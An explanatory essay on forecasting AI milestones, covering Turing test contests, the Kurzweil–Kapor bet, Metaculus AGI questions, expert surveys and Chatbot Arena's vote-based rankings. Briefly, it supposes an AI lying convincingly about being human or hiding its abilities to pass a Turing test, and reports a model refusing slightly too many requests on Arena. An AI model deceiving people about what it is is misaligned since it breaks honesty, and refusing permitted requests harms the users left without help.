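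Two more questions were about a contest that tested language understanding without conversation. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that people resolve by common sense. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. In *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, the Metaculus user Anthony asked whether that year's contest would bring significant progress. Anthony (2018) also asked what the best score would be in the following round, in *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI*.

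| Question | Forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Amazon award the $1 million in 2017? | 82 | 22% | No |
| Will a program pass the silver Turing test by 2026? | 791 | 60% (middle half: 40–75%) | Pending in December 2024 |
| When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal? | 5 | July 2031 (middle half: May 2026 to June 2037) | Ambiguous |
| Will the 2018 Winograd contest bring significant progress? | 72 | 33% | Ambiguous |
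| What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd contest? | 77 | 88.7 | Ambiguous |

Only the Alexa question has a clear result. A forecast on these questions could fail even if it was right about the technology, because the organisers might never hold the test or the wording might leave people arguing about what counts as a pass.

The Alexa forecast did well on the technology. The outcome was No, so its Brier score is

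(0.22 − 0)² ≈ 0.048

A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The contest went ahead as planned, and the winning socialbot lasted only about half of the required 20 minutes in the final.

This doesn't show that the forecasters were well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 22% of the events they give a 22% chance actually happen. Someone who had said 1% would have scored even better (0.0001), and a single outcome can't show which of the two had judged the odds correctly. Checking a 22% forecast to within ten percentage points would take about 66 independent questions that all received that forecast. The later Alexa rounds don't help much, because even if the chance of a winner had been 22% in each of the five rounds, there would still have been a 29% chance that nobody won any of them (0.78⁵).

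The 22% is also only the crowd's final forecast. Metaculus gives the crowd a "baseline score" of 46.1 for this question, on a scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. A steady 22% would have scored about 64, so the crowd was probably less sure of a No for much of the time.

The Loebner medal question had little to do with the technology. It opened on 24 September 2021, two years after the last contest. Its five forecasters were almost certain that somebody would win the medal this century, with only 0.5% on a date after 2100. They gave a 10.4% chance to a date before 20 October 2021, less than four weeks after the question opened. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous on 27 October, presumably because nobody was left to award the medal.

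Metaculus gives no reason for its rulings on the two Winograd questions. A cancelled contest would explain both. Vague wording could also explain the 2018 ruling, since people can easily disagree about what counts as "significant" progress.

How well forecasters did on the silver Turing test could depend on which experiments Metaculus accepts. The site had closed the question by December 2024, so every forecast came before Jones and Bergen published GPT-4.5's results in 2025. The conversations in their study lasted five minutes, compared with 25 in the later Loebner finals. If Metaculus accepts the GPT-4.5 result as a pass, the crowd's 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16. If it requires the longer format and nobody met those conditions in time, the score is 0.36.

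Forecasters on a stricter question barely reacted to the GPT-4.5 result. In February 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was December 2028. By October, after the result had appeared, the median had moved five months later, to May 2029. Some drift like this is normal because each month without a pass rules out some early dates. But a trader on *AGI When?*, a play-money market that requires a test of at least two hours, called the result strong evidence that AI could already pass a full Turing test or would very soon. The market's creator still described its criteria as a draft, so traders were also betting on what the final rules would be.

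The investor Rob Toews predicted in Forbes that an AI system would pass a Turing test for speech in 2025, and the play-money market *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech* tracked his prediction. In November 2025 the price was 76%, according to a list of related markets on *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing*. The market resolved No in December, which gives the November price a Brier score of 0.58, much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. But the market's creator had promised to follow Toews's decision, so traders may have been wrong about the technology, or right about it but wrong about how strict Toews would be.

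### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The best-known wager on the Turing test has much more detailed rules. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicts that no computer will have passed the test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bets that one will. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

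*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the full procedure. A committee with one member for each side and a neutral third picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours each, which comes to eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. A full session has at least three trials, or 72 hours of interviews. In Jones and Bergen's longest experiment, by comparison, each game lasted 15 minutes.

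To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must classify it as human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median rank of two of the three foils.

Even a perfect imitation could fail by bad luck. If each judge picked exactly one of the four candidates at random as the machine, the computer would fool at least two judges 84% of the time. It would still have to do well enough in the rankings to pass.

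Despite this detail, the rules don't state how many of the three trials the computer must pass. The committee would have to choose, and its choice could decide the bet. A program with a 50% chance of passing each trial has an 88% chance overall if it needs one pass, 50% if it needs two, and 13% if it needs all three.

Kurzweil has not tried to win on an easy version of the test. When Warwick announced in 2014 that Goostman had passed, Kurzweil published a transcript of his own conversation with the program and found it lacking, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims before a computer really passed.

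The bet could also end without any test. Kapor wins if no computer has passed by the end of 2029. The rules provide for a final session that year, but if it fell through, Kapor would win even if existing programs could pass easily. The two men may also agree to change the rules if the procedure proves unfair or infeasible, and they could perhaps use that power to accept somebody else's experiment in place of their own test.

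In October 2025, 525 Metaculus forecasters gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor* (Barnett, 2020). Traders using play money were less confident, putting his chance at 60% in July 2025 on *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which would count only the test arranged by the Long Now Foundation.

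Leaving aside a private settlement, Kurzweil's chance is a product:

P(Kurzweil wins) = P(the test takes place) × P(a computer passes, if it does)

If both crowds thought a computer had a 95% chance of passing once the test was held, Metaculus' 85% would imply an 89% chance that the test takes place, and the market's 60% would imply 63%. The whole disagreement could be about whether a small foundation will organise several days of interviews. Readers can't tell from the published probabilities how much each crowd worried about that, so they can't take either figure as a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

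### A Turing test with three other conditions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. One of its questions is often cited as a forecast of the Turing test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives the superforecasters' answer as 2060 and the domain experts' as 2045.

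The institute's own account, which it wrote with Rose Hadshar in 2023, has slightly different numbers and a much more demanding question. It asked for the date of the first single AI system that could do all of the following:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test;
- answer questions well across diverse fields;
- do well on interview-level programming problems;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

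| Group | People who answered | Median date | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| Experts on AI | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

The difference between 2045 and 2046 hardly matters, especially with nine people. The extra conditions matter more, because a system can't meet all four conditions before some system passes the Turing test. Anyone who answered 2060 may have expected a pass much earlier, but the tournament didn't collect a separate date for the Turing test.

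Some participants expected the Turing test requirement to be met sooner. According to Hadshar, one team argued in its notes that language models might meet it within a decade if they kept improving as they had from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Astral Codex Ten judged in 2023 that GPT-4 was very close to passing the tournament's version, and that the experts therefore looked better than the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute hasn't scored either group on this question because it is still open. But its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, including four on AI capabilities. For each of these four, the table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. The first three are standard sets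 of test questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Their forecast of 2060 therefore looks too late, though four questions are weak evidence about a fifth. Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and domain experts. Individuals in both groups also did no better than a simple formula that extended current trends.

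### Were people generally too slow on AI?

A larger set of forecasts, from 2016, at first suggested that experts had the pace about right. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. None of the tasks was a Turing test, and the closest was providing telephone banking services as well as a human, which the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of doing by 2022.

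A review in early 2023 judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 and gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21. If they had expected every task to take half as long again, they would have scored 0.26. That sounds like good judgement, but a person who knew that ten tasks would succeed, and nothing about which ones, could have given each a 31% chance and also scored 0.21. (Nobody knew the total in 2016, of course.)

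Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the forecasts were far less accurate. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander compares the two rounds and finds that the experts' 2016 predictions were too early about as often as they were too late. Their 2022 predictions were too late for nine tasks and too early for none. ChatGPT achieved five of those tasks within about three months, though the experts had expected them to take four to ten years. The experts also predicted that AI could win at the World Series of Poker in 2027, although the judges thought a program had reached that level in 2019.

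Alexander suspects that many experts had no detailed model of progress and named a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem. Someone who always answers "six years" will be right if the problem takes six years to solve, but badly wrong if asked again just before it is solved. If all the experts had answered this way, the median predicted date would have moved back by six years between the two surveys, which were six years apart. It moved back by three. If Alexander is right, the success of the 2016 forecasts was partly luck, and a forecaster shouldn't rely on it when judging similar experts' dates for a Turing test.

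Specialist forecasters have also found AI difficult. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for a Metaculus tournament on AI progress that offered cash prizes. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had a clear answer, and Prieto (2023) scored the crowd's forecasts in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. The crowd averaged 0.70 on a scale where higher is better and spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers earns 0. Its average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17.

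The forecasters underestimated how well AI systems would score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. When Prieto pooled the questions, he found no overall bias toward over- or underestimating progress. He also found no sign that forecasts made two years ahead were worse than those made less than a year ahead.

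Forecasters could make opposite errors on benchmarks and conversation prizes. A laboratory can run a benchmark as soon as a new model is ready, so an improvement soon shows up in the score. A Turing test or an Alexa final needs recruited judges, money and an organiser who still wants to hold it. A forecaster who has learned from the benchmark record to expect faster progress might therefore be right about the models but predict too early a date for winning a prize.

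Grace's survey was designed to remove that dependence. It counted a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not any chose to. This makes the forecasts harder to score. The experts surveyed in 2016 gave a 90% chance that AI would beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2022. No program had done so by 2023, and Alexander counts this as the one result outside their 90% range. But laboratories had little reason to spend a year on *Angry Birds*, so the experts may have been right that it was feasible.

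## Does passing a conversation test mean that general AI is near?

Many forecasters cared about the Turing test because they thought a pass would mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close. AGI has no agreed definition, but it usually means a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work. A judge can ask about a film, a logic puzzle or a family quarrel, so a program that answers as well as a person would seem to need knowledge, reasoning, memory and some grasp of how people feel. Computer scientists call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would take human-level intelligence, and unrestricted conversation is a common example.

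In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) suggest that the parts of a mind depend on one another so heavily that a system missing one may do much worse than a complete one. If so, abilities would tend to develop together, and human-like conversation would be a sign that the other abilities were close.

Language models have not developed so evenly. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapts psychologists' tests of human ability to score AI systems in ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 gets 27% overall and GPT-5 gets 57%, with a critical weakness in storing long-term memories. Yet GPT-5 won 59% of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games. A short chat with a stranger hardly tests long-term memory, so a program can pass without it.

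Imitating a person also takes skills that a general intelligence could do without. One expert quoted in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) thought Nobel-quality science might be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test has to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another said the machine would have to fake human irrationality and emotions. A trader on *AGI When?* said that if developers trained an AGI to be consistently truthful, judges would easily detect it, however intelligent it was. A judge could also identify a commercial chatbot by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because it would explain that it can't help with that, while most people would say they have no idea.

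How much a pass should change a forecaster's mind depends on a ratio:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | AGI is near) / P(pass | AGI is not near)

How strongly a pass points to AGI depends on how much more likely an AGI is to pass than a lesser system. An AGI that truthfully reveals it is a machine is less likely to pass. A persona that wins judges over with slang and typos makes a lesser system more likely to pass. A pass is strong evidence only if systems far from AGI rarely pass. That may be true of a long test with expert judges, but it is doubtful for five minutes of small talk.

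People still disagree about what the existing passes mean. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, cites GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, reported in March 2025, as evidence that AI has already reached human level. In a survey also published in March 2025, 76% of leading researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

### The "weakly general AI" question

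The best-known forecast to use a Turing test as a sign of general AI is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), a question by the user Anthony. "Weakly general" is a later label. An early copy has the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, and defines AGI as a single system that can do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver medal;
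- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten SAT papers in training;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified" enough that it can, for example, explain its answer to an exam problem or report on its progress in the game. Four specialised programs bundled together would therefore not count as general.

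*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that the first criterion is the hardest because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it, while the questions on an exam are fixed. When the post appeared, in the GPT-4 era, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four criteria by July 2024. The post described that outcome as hard to imagine, and no system met all four by then.

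Other forecasters have worried more about the video game. One trader bet against weak AGI in Manifold's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified" requirement. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, claimed that the game was the only requirement left. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test.

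Mollick's count is generous. He names three different models, although a newer one can presumably do what the older ones did. The SAT criterion limits what a model may have seen in training, and outsiders can't check whether GPT-4 met that limit. GPT-4.5 passed in five-minute conversations, which were much shorter than those in the later Loebner finals.

He may well be right that the game is a real obstacle, though. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had 2026 models play part of the card game *Earthborne Rangers* 10 or 30 times each, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Their scores didn't improve with practice, and stayed far below an expert human's 20 out of 21. This suggests that a model can converse very well and still learn very little from playing a game. The Atari task is slightly different, because a developer could train a system on *Montezuma's Revenge*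 itself.

### Why the date kept moving

The crowd's median date has changed a lot. According to The Decoder, it was around 2050 in early 2020, when about 20 people had answered. It later moved to October 2042, and about a year after that to January 2026, when there were 747 forecasters. The median was 18 October 2025 when the Manifold market opened. Sometime before December 2024, it moved later on Metaculus, to 12 November 2027.

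The table shows the more recent medians and those for a harder Metaculus question about the first "general" AI system, where copies include both.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | – |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
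| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later. Forecasters might have become more pessimistic about the technology, or they might have realised that nobody would run the test.

Neither explanation is needed for much of the slippage. The median forecast date was two years away in November 2025 and still about two years away in July 2026. A forecast drifts like this when people keep expecting something soon and it doesn't happen.

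Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median date for the harder question moved about eight months earlier, while the weakly general date moved ten months later. This is the best evidence that forecasters weren't growing more pessimistic about AI, since pessimism should have pushed both dates back. They seem instead to have expected AI to keep improving but seen no sign that anyone would settle the easier question. However, different forecasters may have answered the two questions, and the comparison doesn't cover the six-month jump between August and October 2025.

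Forecasters' comments don't settle the issue. In October 2025, users could vote on "key factors" behind the forecast for Anthony's question. The two with the most votes were a war over Taiwan and a joke about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna. None of the five factors displayed mentioned a Turing test.

A laboratory could also settle the question without holding a contest or hiring judges. Under the early rules on Metaculus, a "confident credible statement" from a system's developers is enough. If people dispute it, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. But the laboratory would have to claim that its system can pass for human, and few companies would want to advertise that.

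By October 2026 the Metaculus date for weakly general AI had moved almost a year earlier again, and the date for general AI had moved about two years earlier. The Loebner contest was still defunct, so forecasters had probably reacted to new models. They put a 25% chance on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of these predictions are probably out of date, but they could still be right. Under the rules, the milestone's date is when a system's abilities are first publicly described, even if people only later agree that it qualified.

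In October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the crowd's median forecast was 2028. It was still 2028 in July 2026, after nearly four years of rapid progress. Someone who judged AI's progress by the forecast year alone would have missed almost all of it.

### How long after a pass?

Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) collects forecasts of the time between a silver Turing test being passed and AGI. The median is about 1.3 years, and the middle half of the forecast runs from 1.06 to 2.53 years. Only 41 people have answered since May 2020, so the decimals don't mean much.

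The question is based on the assumption that the Turing test is passed first. If "AGI" is defined as Metaculus defined it in early 2020, this must be true, because passing a silver Turing test is one of the four criteria. In that case, 1.3 years is only the time it would take to meet the other three criteria (the exam, the Winograd schemas and the video game). It is not evidence about whether good conversation leads to broader abilities.

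If AGI means something more demanding, 1.3 years is hard to square with the site's other forecasts. The harder question requires, among other things, a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of it for play-money traders. In October 2025 its median was more than five and a half years after the one for weakly general AI, and a year later the gap was still over three years. Counting from the silver test could only lengthen the gap, since a weakly general system must already have passed that test. (The gap between two medians isn't the same as a median gap, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.)

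GPT-4.5's result in March 2025 allows a rough check of the forecast. If that result counts as a silver pass, the median forecast implied AGI by about July 2026. The question on weakly general AI was still open in October 2026, but the forecast's middle half extends to autumn 2027, so it hasn't clearly failed yet.

### The order in which milestones fell

In an older survey, *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) asked 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI when they expected four milestones, without assuming what order they would come in: passing a Turing test, solving problems as well as an American third-grader (aged about eight), doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human intelligence. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) gives their median dates for passing the Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

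The experts agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other three milestones, but they disagreed on most of the remaining order. According to destinyland's summary on the news site Slashdot, *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, seven of the 21 experts expected Nobel-quality work within 20 years. One participant thought the third-grade milestone might come first, because advances in language processing could be enough for an AI to pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a child.

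These people were probably more optimistic than most AI researchers, as AI Impacts points out, because they had chosen to attend a conference on building AGI. They also didn't all have the same test in mind. When some asked which Turing test the survey meant, the researchers told them to assume an hour-long one, because chatbots might game a five-minute version. So although GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test 15 years before the median date, that doesn't show that the experts were too pessimistic.

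Meanwhile, AI has achieved high scores on some very hard mathematics tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a problem set that Epoch AI maintains. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It also reports that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to be useful.

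The order therefore depends on which Turing test counts. A model passed the five-minute version with ordinary judges about 18 months before AI beat FrontierMath Tier 4. But no published experiment shows a model passing an hour-long test or convincing a panel of experts, so by that standard the mathematics came first. This partly supports the expert who thought difficult science might be easier than impersonation. The support is only partial because FrontierMath's problems have known answers, while a Nobel-quality scientist also has to find a problem worth solving. Models may also have yet to pass the harder conversation test only because nobody has tried it on the latest ones.

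Laboratories have good reasons to improve a model's reasoning before teaching it to pass as human. A computer can check many mathematical answers automatically, and customers will pay for a model that reasons well. Goertzel and colleagues saw no compelling reason to spend time and money on teaching a machine to disguise its abilities. In the comments on *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a reader suggested that AI might automate its own research and development first and pass the silver test soon afterwards. The post's author agreed that this was possible in the longer run. In that case, a pass on the Turing test would come too late to serve as an early warning.

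### A longer and better-informed test

In 2022 Matthew Barnett, who had written the Metaculus question on the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, tried to repair the Turing test by asking when an AI would first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" one. Each of the three words has a definition:

- *Long* means that the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- *Informed* means that all the judges and human participants have an expert understanding of current AI and of how it fails.
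- *Adversarial* means that the judges do their best to expose the machine, while the humans do their best to show that they are human.

The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five human participants, this means rating it above at least one of them. This rule removes most of the risk that a perfect program would fail by chance, as it could in a Loebner final. Suppose four judges can't distinguish one AI from five people, so they rank all six at random. Each judge then has a 1/6 chance of putting the AI last, and the AI passes 98% of the time, compared with 69% in a four-judge Loebner final.

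The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) used a similar test to define AGI, but compared the AI with a person in the top 5% who can consult experts on various topics. Knowing too much, such as the exact population of Norway, then no longer reveals which one is the machine, because the human can ask an expert. Samotsvety still warned that judges might be able to identify an AGI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable.

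Forecasters expect "weakly general" AI to arrive before a machine passes the strict test. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for Barnett's question was May 2029, with the middle half of forecasts falling between November 2026 and October 2033. That median was 19 months later than the one for weakly general AI. The order makes sense because the silver criterion could be met with a short test and ordinary judges, which would be much easier.

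Passing Barnett's version would be much stronger evidence of general ability, because a model is unlikely to get through two hours with experts on style alone. The problem of who would run the test remains. The question resolves when someone publishes a credible account of a suitable test, so an organiser must be willing to assemble experts on both sides, and a laboratory must be willing to supply a model that lies convincingly about being human. On *AGI When?*, one trader said that building an AGI able to lie this way might be foolish and dangerous.

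## Do users' votes between chatbots track capability better?

Unlike the contests, Chatbot Arena doesn't have to recruit judges, because people come to the website for free answers to their own questions. LMSYS, a research group, opened the site in April 2023, and it was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Its text ranking of 22 November 2026 includes 9.2 million votes on 427 language models (Arena, 2026).

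Users' votes between chatbots separate strong models from weak ones fairly well, and they have been less affected by users' rising expectations than absolute judgements have. They are much less useful for deciding which leading model is most capable.

### From a vote to a score

A user types a prompt, and Arena shows replies from two models side by side, hiding the models' names until the user votes. The user can vote immediately for the left reply, the right reply, a tie or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models first.

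*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the website's founding paper, describes the first 240,000 votes. The average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most users voted after a single reply. They asked for things like poems, database queries, medical information and travel plans. Most votes are therefore about which model handles a request better, whereas the chatbot prizes tested social conversation. Chiang and colleagues asked users to choose between replies instead of scoring them because they saw little hope of getting so many strangers to apply the same rating scale.

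A simple percentage of wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model one score and predicts each vote from the difference between two scores. On the 400-point scale familiar from chess ratings, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two Arena scores. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 64%. A therefore wins about 64% of the votes. (Chiang and colleagues write the formula with *e* in place of 10 and without the 400, which changes the units but none of the predictions.)

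A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A gets 64 of 100 votes against B, and B gets 64 of 100 against C. The best fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, which predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if users have never compared the two. That prediction can fail if C is good at exactly the things A is bad at, because a single score per model then can't describe all three results.

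### Why there is no equivalent of 4 out of 5

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model's score would change none of the predictions. An Arena score of 1,500 therefore only describes how a model does against the others on the list. The Alexa Prize, by contrast, could set a target of 4.0 out of 5 because a rating is at least meant to describe one conversation by itself.

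That makes the score awkward as a milestone, but it also protects it from changes in what people expect. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It kept only comparisons between models that had not changed, such as dated versions that a company had promised not to alter. This ruled out changes in the models as the reason if people judged the same two differently a year later.

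People did become harsher. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. In the fourteen pairs that users had judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise also appeared when Chen and colleagues followed the same voters over time, though they identified voters by network address, which several people can share. It remained after they accounted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts.

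Users' choices between models did not drift in the same way. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast. The harsher verdicts make it more plausible that Alexa customers had also become harder to please, as Amazon's staff suspected, although people who vote on a website may differ from people who talk to a smart speaker.

Head-to-head scores showed much more progress than the share of "both are bad" votes did. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 points. Over the same period, the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site went from 19.4% to 20.6%, so a forecaster who tracked only that share would have thought that chatbots were not improving.

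### Users against experts

Stable votes could still be wrong, so Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to rejudge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students spent three to five minutes on each comparison, without knowing which model was which, and used a search engine to check facts.

| GPT-4-Turbo against | Win rate, users | Win rate, experts | Users agree with experts | Experts agree with each other |
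|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 81% | 87–89% | 73–78% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76% | 83–89% | 74–83% | 79% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. The agreement between users and experts is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the time whoever was judging. Two people who picked it as often as these users and experts did, but otherwise chose at random, would agree 67% to 75% of the time, depending on how ties were counted. A single vote is therefore a poor guide to which reply an expert would prefer.

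Users and experts ranked the models in the same order, and the average of many weak judgements can be accurate, as it was for the Alexa ratings. But the users' votes made the gap look smaller. Their 81% against Llama-2-13B implies a lead of about 250 points, while the experts' figures imply 330 to 370. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement to users who made mistakes or missed factual errors. If newer models make fewer and subtler errors, users will probably miss a larger share of them.

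### Votes against tests with right answers

Two analyses compare Arena's ranking with newer tests. *TRUEBench* (2025) tests how well models meet the requirements that people give a work assistant. Its ranking of up to 31 models had a correlation of over 0.9 with the rankings on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult questions with known answers. Its correlation with Arena's ranking was lower, at 0.74. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) used private questions, which are less likely to be in models' training data, and found a rank correlation with Arena of up to 0.70.

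These correlations are solid, so the votes contain a lot of information about ability. But Arena's ranking agrees with *TRUEBench* noticeably less than the two exams do. Both analyses also cover models of very different quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The agreement would probably be weaker among ten models all near the top.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings measure how persuasive a reply is to typical users with typical questions, not how a model performs over a long task with real consequences. The point about long tasks is fair, since early conversations averaged 1.3 turns. The point about persuasion goes too far, because a ranking based on persuasiveness alone would be unlikely to have a correlation of 0.7 with results on private test questions unless persuasive models also tend to be more knowledgeable. That may be partly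 true, which is why the effects of style and substance are so hard to separate.

### Length, lists and emoji

In 2024 GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, came surprisingly close to the top of the ranking. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined the model's battles, particularly those with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed the result to GPT-4o-mini's distinctive style, with many lists and line breaks, and to Claude refusing slightly too many requests.

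LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, an adjustment for a reply's length and its markdown (formatting such as headings and bullet points). The method adds a style term to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimates its size from the votes. Suppose a reply twice as long as its rival gains as many votes as a 50-point lead would bring. A model that scores 1,450 and always writes twice as much as its opponents would then get an adjusted score of 1,400. LMSYS applied the adjustment to real votes, found that the ranking changed, and concluded that style had a strong effect.

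The adjustment can also remove too much. A reply may be longer because it explains a useful extra step, and the adjustment does not distinguish that from padding. It also corrects only for features the organisers have chosen to measure, and developers can change a model's manner faster than the organisers can measure it. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* noted that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and extended the method to emoji and to how positive a reply sounds.

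### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism and examines about two million battles. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, which the paper acknowledges. The researchers found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena at once and published only the best result. Meta had 27 such versions on the main site leading up to the release of Llama 4, its 2025 family of models, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. The researchers found no academic laboratory that did the same.

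Picking the best of many results raises the score partly through luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company allowed to publish whichever score is higher benefits from that noise. With a margin of error of 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

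A company that tries many versions can also make a real gain, because it will tend to find one that Arena's users like more. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them, though some of that gap may be luck too. LMArena considers this kind of testing a benefit because it helps companies identify their best models. It is a benefit if the goal is to match users' taste, but it is a problem for anyone who uses the score as a proxy for ability, because companies are selecting for the score itself.

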